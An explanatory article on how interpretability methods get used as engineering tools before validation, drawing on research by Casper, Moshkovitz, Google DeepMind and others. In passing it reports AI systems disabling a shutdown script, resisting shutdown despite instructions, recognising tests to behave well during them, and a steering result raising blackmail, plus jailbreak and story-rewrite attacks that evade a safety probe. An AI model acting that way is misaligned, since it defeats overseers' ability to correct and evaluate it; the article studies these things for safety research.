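# How interpretability methods come to be used as engineering tools before they are validated

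## What it means to use an interpretability method as a tool

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to describe what happens inside a trained model. Engineers build a neural network by running a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Interpretability is needed because nobody writes down the rules the network uses to tell a healthy lung from a diseased one or pick the next word of a sentence, and the weights are hard to interpret. As the network processes an input, it computes further numbers, called activations, which are just as hard to interpret.

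An interpretability method is a technique for describing what a model computes or represents, not just what it outputs. Most need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access.

Some researchers want these descriptions for their own sake, much as a biologist wants to know how a cell works. Others use the methods as tools, which means they rely on the descriptions to make a decision about a model or to change it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, defining an action as a decision that a person makes because of an interpretability finding and would not have made otherwise.

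### What the methods produce

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For images, the scores form an attribution map, a kind of heat map laid over the picture. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property, such as deception, and it gives each input a score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active units from a large learned set. Each unit is called a latent, and people usually give it a short label, such as "legal terminology".

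Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Model editing changes selected weights to alter a particular fact or behaviour, such as the city a language model gives as a landmark's location. Both count as interpretability tools because they usually start from a description of where in the network to act.

### One output, four uses

In an invented example, a hospital runs a network that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its portable scanners, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move, print the letters PORT in the upper corner of each picture. Very ill patients have pneumonia more often, so the letters help predict pneumonia, though a doctor would not want the network to use them. An engineer runs feature attribution on some flagged scans and finds that on many of them the attribution map is brightest over the letters.

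The engineer might treat this as a hint that the network may be using the stamp, and check by covering the stamp on fifty scans and running the network again. If the map was misleading, the check wastes an afternoon. Using the method to suggest hypotheses assumes only that it points to things worth checking more often than quick guesses would.

Even when researchers use a tool only for hints, it may not tell them more than they could have guessed without it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) re-examined four published cases in which researchers had used a tool that describes activations in words to work out why a model behaved as it did. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues gave two language models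 only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six tries out of ten. The tool's hints may well have been right, but they could be guessed without examining the model's activations.

Using the map for diagnosis requires more assumptions. Suppose the network flags a patient whose lungs turn out to be healthy, and the hospital asks why. The engineer looks at the map, records "stamp" as the cause in the incident report and ends the investigation. The engineer is assuming that the map shows the cause of this particular output, and that it would have looked different if the cause had been something else, such as the shadow of a rib.

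The hospital could also make the map part of its daily routine, using a program that computes one for every flagged scan and sends the scan to a radiologist whenever more than half of the total score falls in the corner. People would no longer look at the maps themselves. Detecting a behaviour in operation this way assumes that the cut-off separates flags caused by the stamp from sound ones on new scans, with few enough false alarms that radiologists keep taking them seriously.

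Finally, the engineer might use the map to change the model, by switching off the units that respond to the letters or by retraining the network with a penalty for relying on the corner. This assumes that intervening where the map points will work without damaging the network's other skills.

Evidence for one of these uses says little about the next. Say that covering the stamp changes the network's answer on 30 of the 50 scans with a bright corner. As a source of hypotheses the map has done splendidly. As a diagnosis it is wrong for two scans in five. For the detector, the fifty scans leave out half of what the hospital needs to know, because the engineer chose them for their bright corners: a stamp-driven flag that the map missed could not be among them. And the repair can fail even if every map was correct. Portable scanners might also take grainier pictures, and a network that loses the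 stamp in retraining may come to rely on the grain. (It can go the other way too. Retraining sometimes cures a fault that the engineers had diagnosed wrongly.)

### What a test has to measure

Validation is evidence that a method does a stated job under the conditions in which people will use it. The hospital would therefore need four validations of one attribution method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats a description of a model's internals as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Orgad and colleagues apply the same caution to actions. They score a proposal separately on how precisely it states what to do and on how much evidence there is that doing it helps, and they list proposals that are precise but untested.

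A test should compare the new method with a baseline, a method that is simpler or takes less work. For the corner detector, an obvious baseline is a short program that searches the picture for the letters PORT. If the program finds as many of the flags caused by the stamp as the attribution map does, with no more false alarms, the map adds nothing to that job, however faithful it is to the network. For language models, the baseline is often reading the text of the conversation or having another model read it.

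Two common measures of a detector are its false-positive rate and its AUROC. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the detector wrongly flags. AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In an example with seven flagged scans, the share of the map's score in the corner is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for the three that were stamp-driven, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four sound ones. Of the twelve possible pairs of a stamp-driven scan and a sound one, the detector ranks all but one (0.4 and 0.7) correctly, so its AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a cut-off of 0.5, it wrongly flags one of the four sound scans, a false-positive rate of 25%, and misses one of the three stamp-driven ones.

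A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the cut-off somebody has to choose. The problem is worse when positives are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 flags are stamp-driven, and the detector catches 90 of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. It also raises 495 false alarms among the other 9,900 flags, so fewer than one in six of its alarms is correct. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common the positives are.

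Another risk is distribution shift, a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is used on. If the hospital buys scanners that print the letters at the bottom of the picture, a program that checks the upper corner will stop flagging them, and to its users it will look as if there is nothing to flag.

Measuring how well a method does its intended job is often slow or expensive, so researchers use a proxy metric, a measure that stands in for usefulness without testing it. For SAEs, the usual proxy is reconstruction, which is how closely the few active latents, added together, reproduce the original activations. Researchers hope that an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the features the model uses, but checking this requires ground truth, an independently known right answer.

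### Why there is no answer key

People can establish ground truth for an ordinary classifier by labelling examples, such as marking ten thousand emails as spam or not, but nobody has a list of what a neural network actually contains. In the X-ray case, the engineer can test whether the model relies on the stamp by covering it, but only because somebody already suspects the stamp. It is harder to check whether a language model registered, without saying so, that it was being tested, because there is no equivalent of the stamp to cover.

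One way to check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned the right features is to train it on artificial data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations by mixing 3,200 features, about 20 at a time, some common and some rare, and trained four leading SAE designs on them. The reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, and the best recovered 43%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark based on the same idea, scores reconstruction and feature recovery separately. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real language model while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 against 0.90 for normal SAEs on an automated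 test of how interpretable the latents are, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing. The synthetic result applies to real models only to the extent that their activations are structured like the artificial ones, which is a hypothesis. The comparison with partly random SAEs doesn't depend on that hypothesis, and it shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features.

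Another approach is to run a method on something known to contain nothing for it to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time showed a response because it did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for neural networks. Attribution, probes and SAEs have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy. Some information about the words survives even random processing, and a probe can pick it up. So a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The paper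 also raises the possibility that several incompatible explanations may fit one network equally well. For at least some of the questions people ask, there might then be no single correct answer to check a method against, even in principle.

A third substitute for ground truth is the model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test whether a method finds it. However, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as steering talk of food towards Italian dishes, and planted each quirk using up to seven training procedures. They tuned the training so that versions of a quirk showed up about equally often in behaviour, but how easily white-box methods could find the quirk still varied greatly with the procedure. Researchers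 usually add quirks after a model's ordinary training, and these were often easier to find than quirks worked into that training.

Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour that arose in ordinary use, rather than planted flaws, and found its causes by experiment. One model, for example, misdescribed the output range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. They then asked a second model to predict the results of many such experiments, sometimes from the transcript alone and sometimes with one of three interpretability tools, including SAEs. All three tools had helped investigators find planted quirks, but none helped here. Across the settings tried on one of the models, the change in AUROC ran from −0.012 to +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Karvonen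 and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk tends to show up in the activations as a concept that doesn't fit the context, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and the tools seldom show which part of the prompt led to which part of the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection to this test, which is that anyone able to run the experiment doesn't need the tool. Interpretability methods matter most where no experiment can settle the question, so nobody can check them there. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to weaken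 that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. That result was worth knowing before release, but there was no independent figure to show how close 8% is to the rate when the model does not recognise a test.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence should come before use. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, object that the field developed methods before it had settled what they were for or how to judge them. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of such methods, and 44.1% said they had difficulty knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. The same share said that explanations had helped their project significantly. The sample is small, and people who like the methods may have been readier to answer. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind would settle the matter by testing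 how methods perform on concrete tasks that give measurable feedback. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that safety work already needs these methods, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and reading their output may catch less. If that is right, waiting for validation is also risky, and someone has to weigh that risk against the risk of acting on a wrong reading.

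## The case for validating a method before using it

One view is that nobody should rely on a method for a job until someone has shown that it does the job. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set out much of the case for this view in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of posts from 2023. He judged interpretability research by whether it helps people find or fix faults in models, and concluded that most of it had given engineers little they could use.

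### Best cases and average cases

Papers about interpretability methods often show a few examples in which the method gave a clear and sensible answer. Casper objects that hand-picked examples show a method's best case. An engineer can't choose which fault a model has, so the method's average or worst-case performance is what matters. If striking examples are enough to get a paper published, researchers will also tend to improve a method's best case and neglect how it performs elsewhere.

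A recent study in genomics measured how much better an interpretability method's best results can be than its average ones. Biologists train neural networks to predict, for example, whether a protein will attach to a stretch of DNA, then use feature attribution to estimate which positions in the sequence mattered to the prediction. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, had a language model read 3,575 papers on interpretability in genomics. In 86% of them the researchers used a single method, and most reported one to three successes, typically without saying whether they had looked at other cases. Zhou, Huang and Li then tested five attribution methods on networks that predict the binding of five proteins, using more than 88,000 sequences in which biologists had already located the attachment site. All five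 methods did reasonably well for one protein with a long, distinctive site. For two others, whose sites lie in regions rich in particular DNA letters, a method's highest-scoring stretch hardly ever overlapped with the site. The methods failed far more often than they succeeded for most of the proteins, but successful examples were still easy to find.

A method can miss the site and still be right about the network, because the network may have learned to go by the overall mix of letters instead. But the methods also disagreed about the same predictions. On a scale where 1 means two methods rank the positions identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated, the best-matched pair averaged 0.37. Either some of the methods were wrong or they were measuring different things under one name, and a reader who saw the output of only one could not have known this. Zhou, Huang and Li want rules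 similar to those for clinical trials, which require researchers to report the patients a drug harmed as well as those it helped.

Casper thinks an evaluation can be quantitative and test a falsifiable claim, yet still be of no use to an engineer. Suppose a unit in an image network seems to respond to dogs. A researcher can measure how strongly dog pictures activate it, but the unit may do other things as well, and the measurement doesn't show what would happen if someone relied on the label "dog". Casper would want the researcher to use the label, for example by switching the unit off and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs. Casper's examples of weak evaluation include a 2021 paper of Casper's own, which used only proxy metrics to judge ways of grouping neurons.

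Casper and several colleagues tried to build a more useful test. They trained an image network to misbehave whenever a picture contained one of twelve hidden triggers. Then they showed people images produced by nine interpretability methods and asked them to use these as clues to pick each trigger from a list. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, but the results still give an engineer a reason to prefer some methods to others.

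In May 2024, Casper applied the same standard to an Anthropic paper on SAEs for a large language model, after posting ten predictions of what it would do. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) praised the experiments and judged that the paper had done three of the ten things. It had identified latents relevant to safety, which Casper accepted as a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. It had not shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. One commenter asked why the paper's steering examples did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had steered with whatever latents they found and had not compared the results with a baseline. A harder test, Casper said, would have started from a list of desired changes. Casper also admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs a lot of computation before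 anyone can make the first edit.

### Methods before goals

Casper mostly asks for better tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, because a method can only be tested against a goal. They say that building methods before setting goals inverts the natural order of research.

One of their examples is LIME, an attribution method that explains a prediction by observing how the output changes when the input changes slightly. The user has to choose which altered inputs count as close to the original, but the method doesn't specify what aspect of the explanation this choice controls. SAEs have a similar problem. Someone has to decide how many latents may be active at once, and there is no agreed account of how that number relates to the quality of the explanation the latents provide.

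The same vagueness affects how methods are tested. Most researchers agree that an explanation should be faithful, meaning consistent with what the model does. To check whether an attribution map is faithful, researchers can scramble the model's weights and see whether the map changes, hide the parts of the input that scored highest and see whether the output changes, or retrain the model without those parts. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Which test matters depends on the job, and if nobody has stated the job, a researcher can report whichever test the method passes.

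Moshkovitz and colleagues call the result a "phantom" category of evaluation, whose metrics are mathematically precise but practically meaningless. They would treat every metric as a hypothesis about usefulness. In the X-ray example, the hospital could check whether maps with higher faithfulness scores help engineers find more of the flags that the stamp caused. If they don't, the hospital has no reason to choose a method by its faithfulness score.

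They do think that precise goals are possible. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output, for instance that a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £2,000 more. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by running it again. (A true counterfactual can still be useless, if it tells the applicant to be ten years younger.)

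Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that explainability may develop as deep learning did, with researchers trying many methods and the principles emerging later. Engineers found network designs and training procedures that worked well before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. But deep learning had a clear measure of progress. Researchers who changed a network could see whether its predictions improved, and shared benchmarks let them agree on what worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability has no comparable measure, so further methods will probably add to the confusion.

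A commenter on Casper's *EIS II* (2023), one of the posts in the series, made a related objection using early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise. People were probably right to judge those cars gently, but the cars' faults were easy to measure, since any driver could find out how far one went on a charge. Leniency is harder to justify for interpretability methods because nobody has agreed on how to measure their faults.

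The answer about deep learning also weakens part of the case made by the people who give it, though. Deep learning had a measure of progress, but it lacked the definitions and formal properties that Moshkovitz and colleagues also ask for. If someone found a clear measure of progress on a job worth doing, the comparison with deep learning would give no reason to wait for those definitions and properties.

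### How an untested tool could do harm

So far the criticism is mainly that early use wastes research effort. Early use is dangerous only if something goes wrong for the people who rely on the methods. Critics describe parts of how this could happen in different places, and the parts combine into one argument. People see the output of an untested tool and feel reassured without good reason, so they skip other checks that would have worked better. Meanwhile, other people build on the tool, which makes it harder to give up even after someone shows that it doesn't work.

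Sanchez and Yu (2026) make the point about reassurance most directly in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, writing that unreliable methods create a "false sense of security". They do not test this claim. The harms they list at the start of the paper, such as lawyers submitting invented precedents, came from people trusting AI outputs and did not involve interpretability methods.

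Experiments with users provide better evidence. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven data scientists a model that predicted whether a person had a high income, along with one of two tools. One was SHAP, an attribution method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The other was a set of plots for a simple type of model whose workings the plots can show directly. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the eleven participants noticed. One saw the jump, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the plot clearly showed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

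In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed some participants plots with the labels rearranged, so that the inputs that mattered least appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the real plots, but their ratings of whether it was ready for deployment did not differ significantly. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model.

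These results show that people can look at an explanation, miss what is wrong and remain confident. They don't show that the tools caused the confidence, because nobody in either study judged the model without a tool. An experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which Kaur and colleagues cite, comes closer because it compared transparent models with opaque ones. It found that too much transparency could make people more likely to follow a model's mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Kaur and co-authors (2024) later wrote that several other studies had also found misuse and excessive trust, among both practitioners and lay users.

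The income study also complicates the case for validation. The unaltered plots were accurate, and the jump at 38 was visible in them. They would have passed a test of whether they described the model correctly, and people would still have missed the fault. To prevent this kind of harm, validation has to include the people who will read the output.

Some critics think interpretability research has falsely reassured policymakers too. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded that almost anyone in machine-learning research should have known this was false. In *EIS XIII*, Casper blamed the claim partly on the way Anthropic promoted its research.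 Commenters replied that Anthropic's researchers had been open about how much remained to do and that Andreessen Horowitz was at fault. Casper accepted that the researchers had been careful, but still expected that statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contribute to the misconception. That statement comes from the 2024 paper, so it can't explain a briefing from 2023, although earlier announcements might have contributed. Andreessen Horowitz was also arguing against regulation and may have had its own reasons for making the claim, so the episode is weak evidence that interpretability research misled anybody.

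The evidence that tools displace better checks is weaker. In *EIS II*, Casper imagines two researchers trying to fix a real problem from 2015, when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice spends enormous effort tracing the neurons involved, and when a colleague edits the model according to her theory, it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people and suggests adding more, and retraining mostly solves the problem. The parable illustrates how a difficult method could draw attention away from an easy one, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens. According to a commenter, Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla.

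A tool could also lead engineers to check more. An engineer who sees a stamp highlighted on an attribution map may run a check that nobody would otherwise have thought of. To find out which effect is more common, researchers would have to compare the checks that similar teams run with and without a tool, and none of these critics has done that. Zhou, Huang and Li warn that laboratories could waste expensive experiments on bad explanations, but they don't estimate how much would be wasted.

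Tools can become hard to drop partly because people trust the ones that are already popular. In the income study, several participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed also often chose methods for their popularity. If each new user counts the earlier users as evidence, a tool can gain a reputation that no test supports. People won't necessarily keep using it after it does badly in a test, though. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025 after negative results on practical tasks.

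### What the critics concede

These critics differ in how much they would forbid. Zhou, Huang and Li come closest to a rule, telling genomics researchers to evaluate methods before relying on them and to stop if several methods strongly disagree. Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to spend less of its effort on new methods and more on goals and tests. They don't ask for a pause in developing methods or deny that practitioners may find the existing ones useful, so a hospital could agree with them and keep using its attribution maps.

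They also consider the objection that the field is too young for foundations. On this view, many current methods may be broken, and building a theory around them would be a mistake when researchers could discard them and try something else. They reply that foundations don't have to be theorems about existing methods. Stating what an explanation should achieve, and how to tell whether it has, would be useful whichever methods survive. This seems right, and it makes the demand for foundations easier to meet.

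They are less convincing when they answer another objection, that quick empirical work produces insights people can use now. They grant that it may, especially in applied settings, but reply that careful foundations could lead to larger and more lasting advances. They have no data to support this forecast, and it gives little help to someone who has a faulty model today and an untested tool that might find the fault.

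Validation is practical in some fields. Sanchez and Yu point to iterative random forests, a method Yu helped to develop, which trains many decision trees and looks for combinations of inputs that keep appearing together. In fruit flies, published experiments supported 80% of its 20 highest-ranked pairs of interacting factors. In a study of an inherited heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of its five suggestions about genes. These experiments tested claims about biology, so they show that the method leads scientists to real interactions, which is what the scientists wanted, but not that it would explain a language model's answers.

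Moshkovitz and colleagues do not apply their criticism to research on a model's internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding. Casper makes a similar allowance in *EIS XIII*, which describes SAEs as a possible source of useful clues. The exemption is reasonable, but it depends on what the researchers intend, and other people can use a published method for purposes its inventors did not foresee. Some of them will take the method's popularity as a sign that it works.

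## The case for letting performance on a real task decide

Critics of early use want evidence before anyone relies on a method. Other researchers think the best way to get that evidence is to test the method and the best simple alternative on the same useful task and see which does better. On this view, this comparison serves as the validation, and nobody has to settle first whether the method is faithful in general.

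Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind began judging its methods by their usefulness after a frustrating year. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and it spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging its progress mainly by reconstruction. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a better score would let anyone do. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled that the team learned little in the first half of 2024 and much more once it began asking what people could do with SAEs.

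### A goal, a stand-in and the simplest method

The team set out its new procedure in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) turn out well. One such goal is to stop models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. The models for which this matters most don't exist yet, so researchers pick a proxy task that they can attempt on a current model and measure. For this goal, the task might be to suppress the difference in one model that behaves better when tested. The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success would make researchers think the goal was closer. If it wouldn't, they need another task.

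Researchers who use a proxy metric such as reconstruction have to guess whether an SAE with a good score is useful for anything. A proxy task shows whether the method can do an actual job, but they still have to guess whether it will do a similar job on future models.

The task can be modest. Researchers exploring out of curiosity can follow their interest for about two weeks, then look for a prediction of the form "if we change this, the model will do that". The team wants the prediction to be about the model's behaviour. For example, finding that a steering vector built from prompts about tests makes the model blackmail people more often is, in the team's view, stronger evidence than finding that an SAE latent labelled "evaluation awareness" has some causal effect on the model. This is presumably because the latent result depends on the label being right.

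The programme also has a rule that researchers should start with the simplest methods. They should try changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and simple probes, and build something new only when these fail. The team admits to a bias towards fancy techniques, and points out that added complexity brings more settings to choose and more places for bugs.

### Why Gemini blocked its own shutdown

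One of the team's examples applies the rule to a model that solves maths problems at a computer's command line, fetching each one with a command. The model learns that fetching the next problem will trigger its shutdown before it has finished the list. The shutdown script is on the same computer, and the model can disable it. Models sometimes did, even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down".

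The team's long-term goal was to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is, or has a harmless explanation. White-box methods would have taken a lot of resources on a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the team began by reading the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. Gemini seemed confused by its instructions, which were to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. It couldn't do both, and sometimes put the problems first. If that conflict was the cause, stating a clear priority should end the behaviour. The team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took precedence over everything else. Gemini then allowed the shutdown every time, and the team ended the investigation.

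This is decent evidence against the alarming explanation, because a model determined to stay switched on would have had the same reason to disable the script after the change. But the result is about Gemini, and the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could only speculate that models trained on coding tasks treat the script as another puzzle to solve.

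This conclusion did not rely on any white-box method. An SAE study that reached it would have been correct, but would have added nothing to what a person could learn by reading the transcripts for an afternoon.

White-box methods have a better chance when the task rules out easier methods. In another project that the team supervised, every example in a set of training data contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the parts of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept while the model trained.

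### Precise proposals that nobody has tested

Orgad and colleagues also want to judge interpretability by what people can do with it, but they focus more on decisions than on tasks. They call a piece of work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. Their two scales are concreteness (how precisely the work states what to do) and validation (how much evidence there is that doing it helps). Concreteness ranges from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to instructions with implementation details.

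Work can score low on both scales and still be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 paper that described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that stores keys and values. The paper recommended no particular action, but it pointed later researchers towards ways of editing facts in models. At the high end of both scales, researchers have extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from a chess-playing network and taught them to human players, so the action was both specific and tested.

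An interpretability method that people use as a tool before validating it is high on concreteness and low on validation. The hospital's rule for sending scans to a radiologist fits this description on its first day, because a programmer could implement it in a few hours but nobody knows whether it works. Orgad and colleagues put several real proposals in this category, including ways of checking scientific models so that people can trust their predictions.

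Such proposals are risky partly because they are precise. A rule with a cut-off is ready to use, and so can be misapplied, whereas "could inform safety research" doesn't tell anyone to do anything. But precise proposals are also the easiest to test, because they state what to try.

Orgad and colleagues argue that applying a method holds it to a higher standard, because success is evidence that a finding reflects the model and not a quirk of the analysis. This is true up to a point, but retraining can fix a fault that engineers misdiagnosed, so an action can succeed even if the insight behind it is false. Success supports the insight only if the action would probably have failed had the insight been false.

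### Testing probes for live use in Gemini

Google wanted to catch people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Having a second, equally capable language model read every request might double the cost. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations that Gemini computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of probes for this job on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google has since put into live versions of Gemini.

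The job is difficult because requests for help with an attack look a lot like legitimate security work, and somewhat like ordinary programming. Kramár and colleagues put each request in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and they built every test set to differ in some way from the training data. For example, they trained on everyday requests from one Google product and tested on requests from another. They also left very long prompts out of the training data, then tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens (pieces of words), with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of a large body of code.

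They set each probe's cut-off to minimise a weighted error on the validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best in validation. They compared the results with older kinds of probe and with three Gemini models instructed to classify the requests.

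The simplest older design is a linear probe, which scores every token and averages the scores. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study takes a weighted average of the scores within windows of ten tokens and reports the highest average.

| Test set | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
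| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed: attacks inside long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
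| Missed: attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The linear probe performed fairly well on short attacks, and a team that had tested it only on those might have deployed it. But it missed nearly every attack in long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much in these experiments.

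The selected probe performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues then combined the two, using the probe alone for requests with very high or very low probe scores and sending the rest to Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide, and those of most options overlap.

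The probe still has serious weaknesses. It missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested the probes only on users' messages, not on Gemini's replies. They also chose this design partly by its test results, so its reported overall error is probably slightly too low.

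Even with the 0.7% false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain 100 attacks. At the rates for short requests, the probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 78 would be correct. It therefore makes sense to weight false alarms on ordinary traffic so heavily and to have something else check the doubtful cases.

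These tests didn't require knowing what the probe picks up in Gemini's activations. Knowing why the older probes failed on long prompts did help, but that meant understanding a short formula, which is much easier than understanding Gemini.

### Whether understanding has to come first

Most of the resistance to the DeepMind programme concerns what researchers should study. A commenter on the team's post objected that people can rarely predict what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. The commenter argued that researchers will avoid such work if they consider only plans that should be useful within ten years.

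*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were doing useful work turning fine glass into spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into telescope lenses and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships hours before anyone could see them by eye. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar chance to learn what thinking is, and that they should take it whether or not the answer is useful.

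A reader replied that Galileo had not been idly curious, having wrestled for years with the question of whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and edited the post. The story also fits the pragmatic view better than Bau suggests. Anyone on the bell tower who doubted the telescope could wait for the ships to come in. By the time Galileo turned it on Jupiter, the instrument had already passed a test on a real task with a checkable answer. (A sceptic could still have asked whether an instrument that works on ships also works on planets, which is the usual trouble with proxy tasks.)

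The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may well produce the biggest discoveries and that some of the field should keep doing it. It also says that its own members disagree about how much of this research there should be. It argues that researchers enjoy such work and so probably do too much of it, though it admits that it finds this hard to measure. The team also thinks AGI might arrive within two to five years, which makes early results more valuable. This reason for urgency is weaker for someone who expects AGI much later.

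*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives a more practical reason to put understanding first. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, compares a fix that works for unknown reasons to changing vaguely relevant software settings until the program runs again, because you have no idea when it will break. Someone who knows why a fix works can often tell which changes would stop it working, and that matters because future AI will probably differ a lot from today's.

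The linear probe fits this description well, because it worked on short prompts and failed on long ones. But researchers found the failure by testing the probe on long prompts, without a deep understanding of Gemini. Gao's argument is strongest for changes that people don't think to test or can't test yet.

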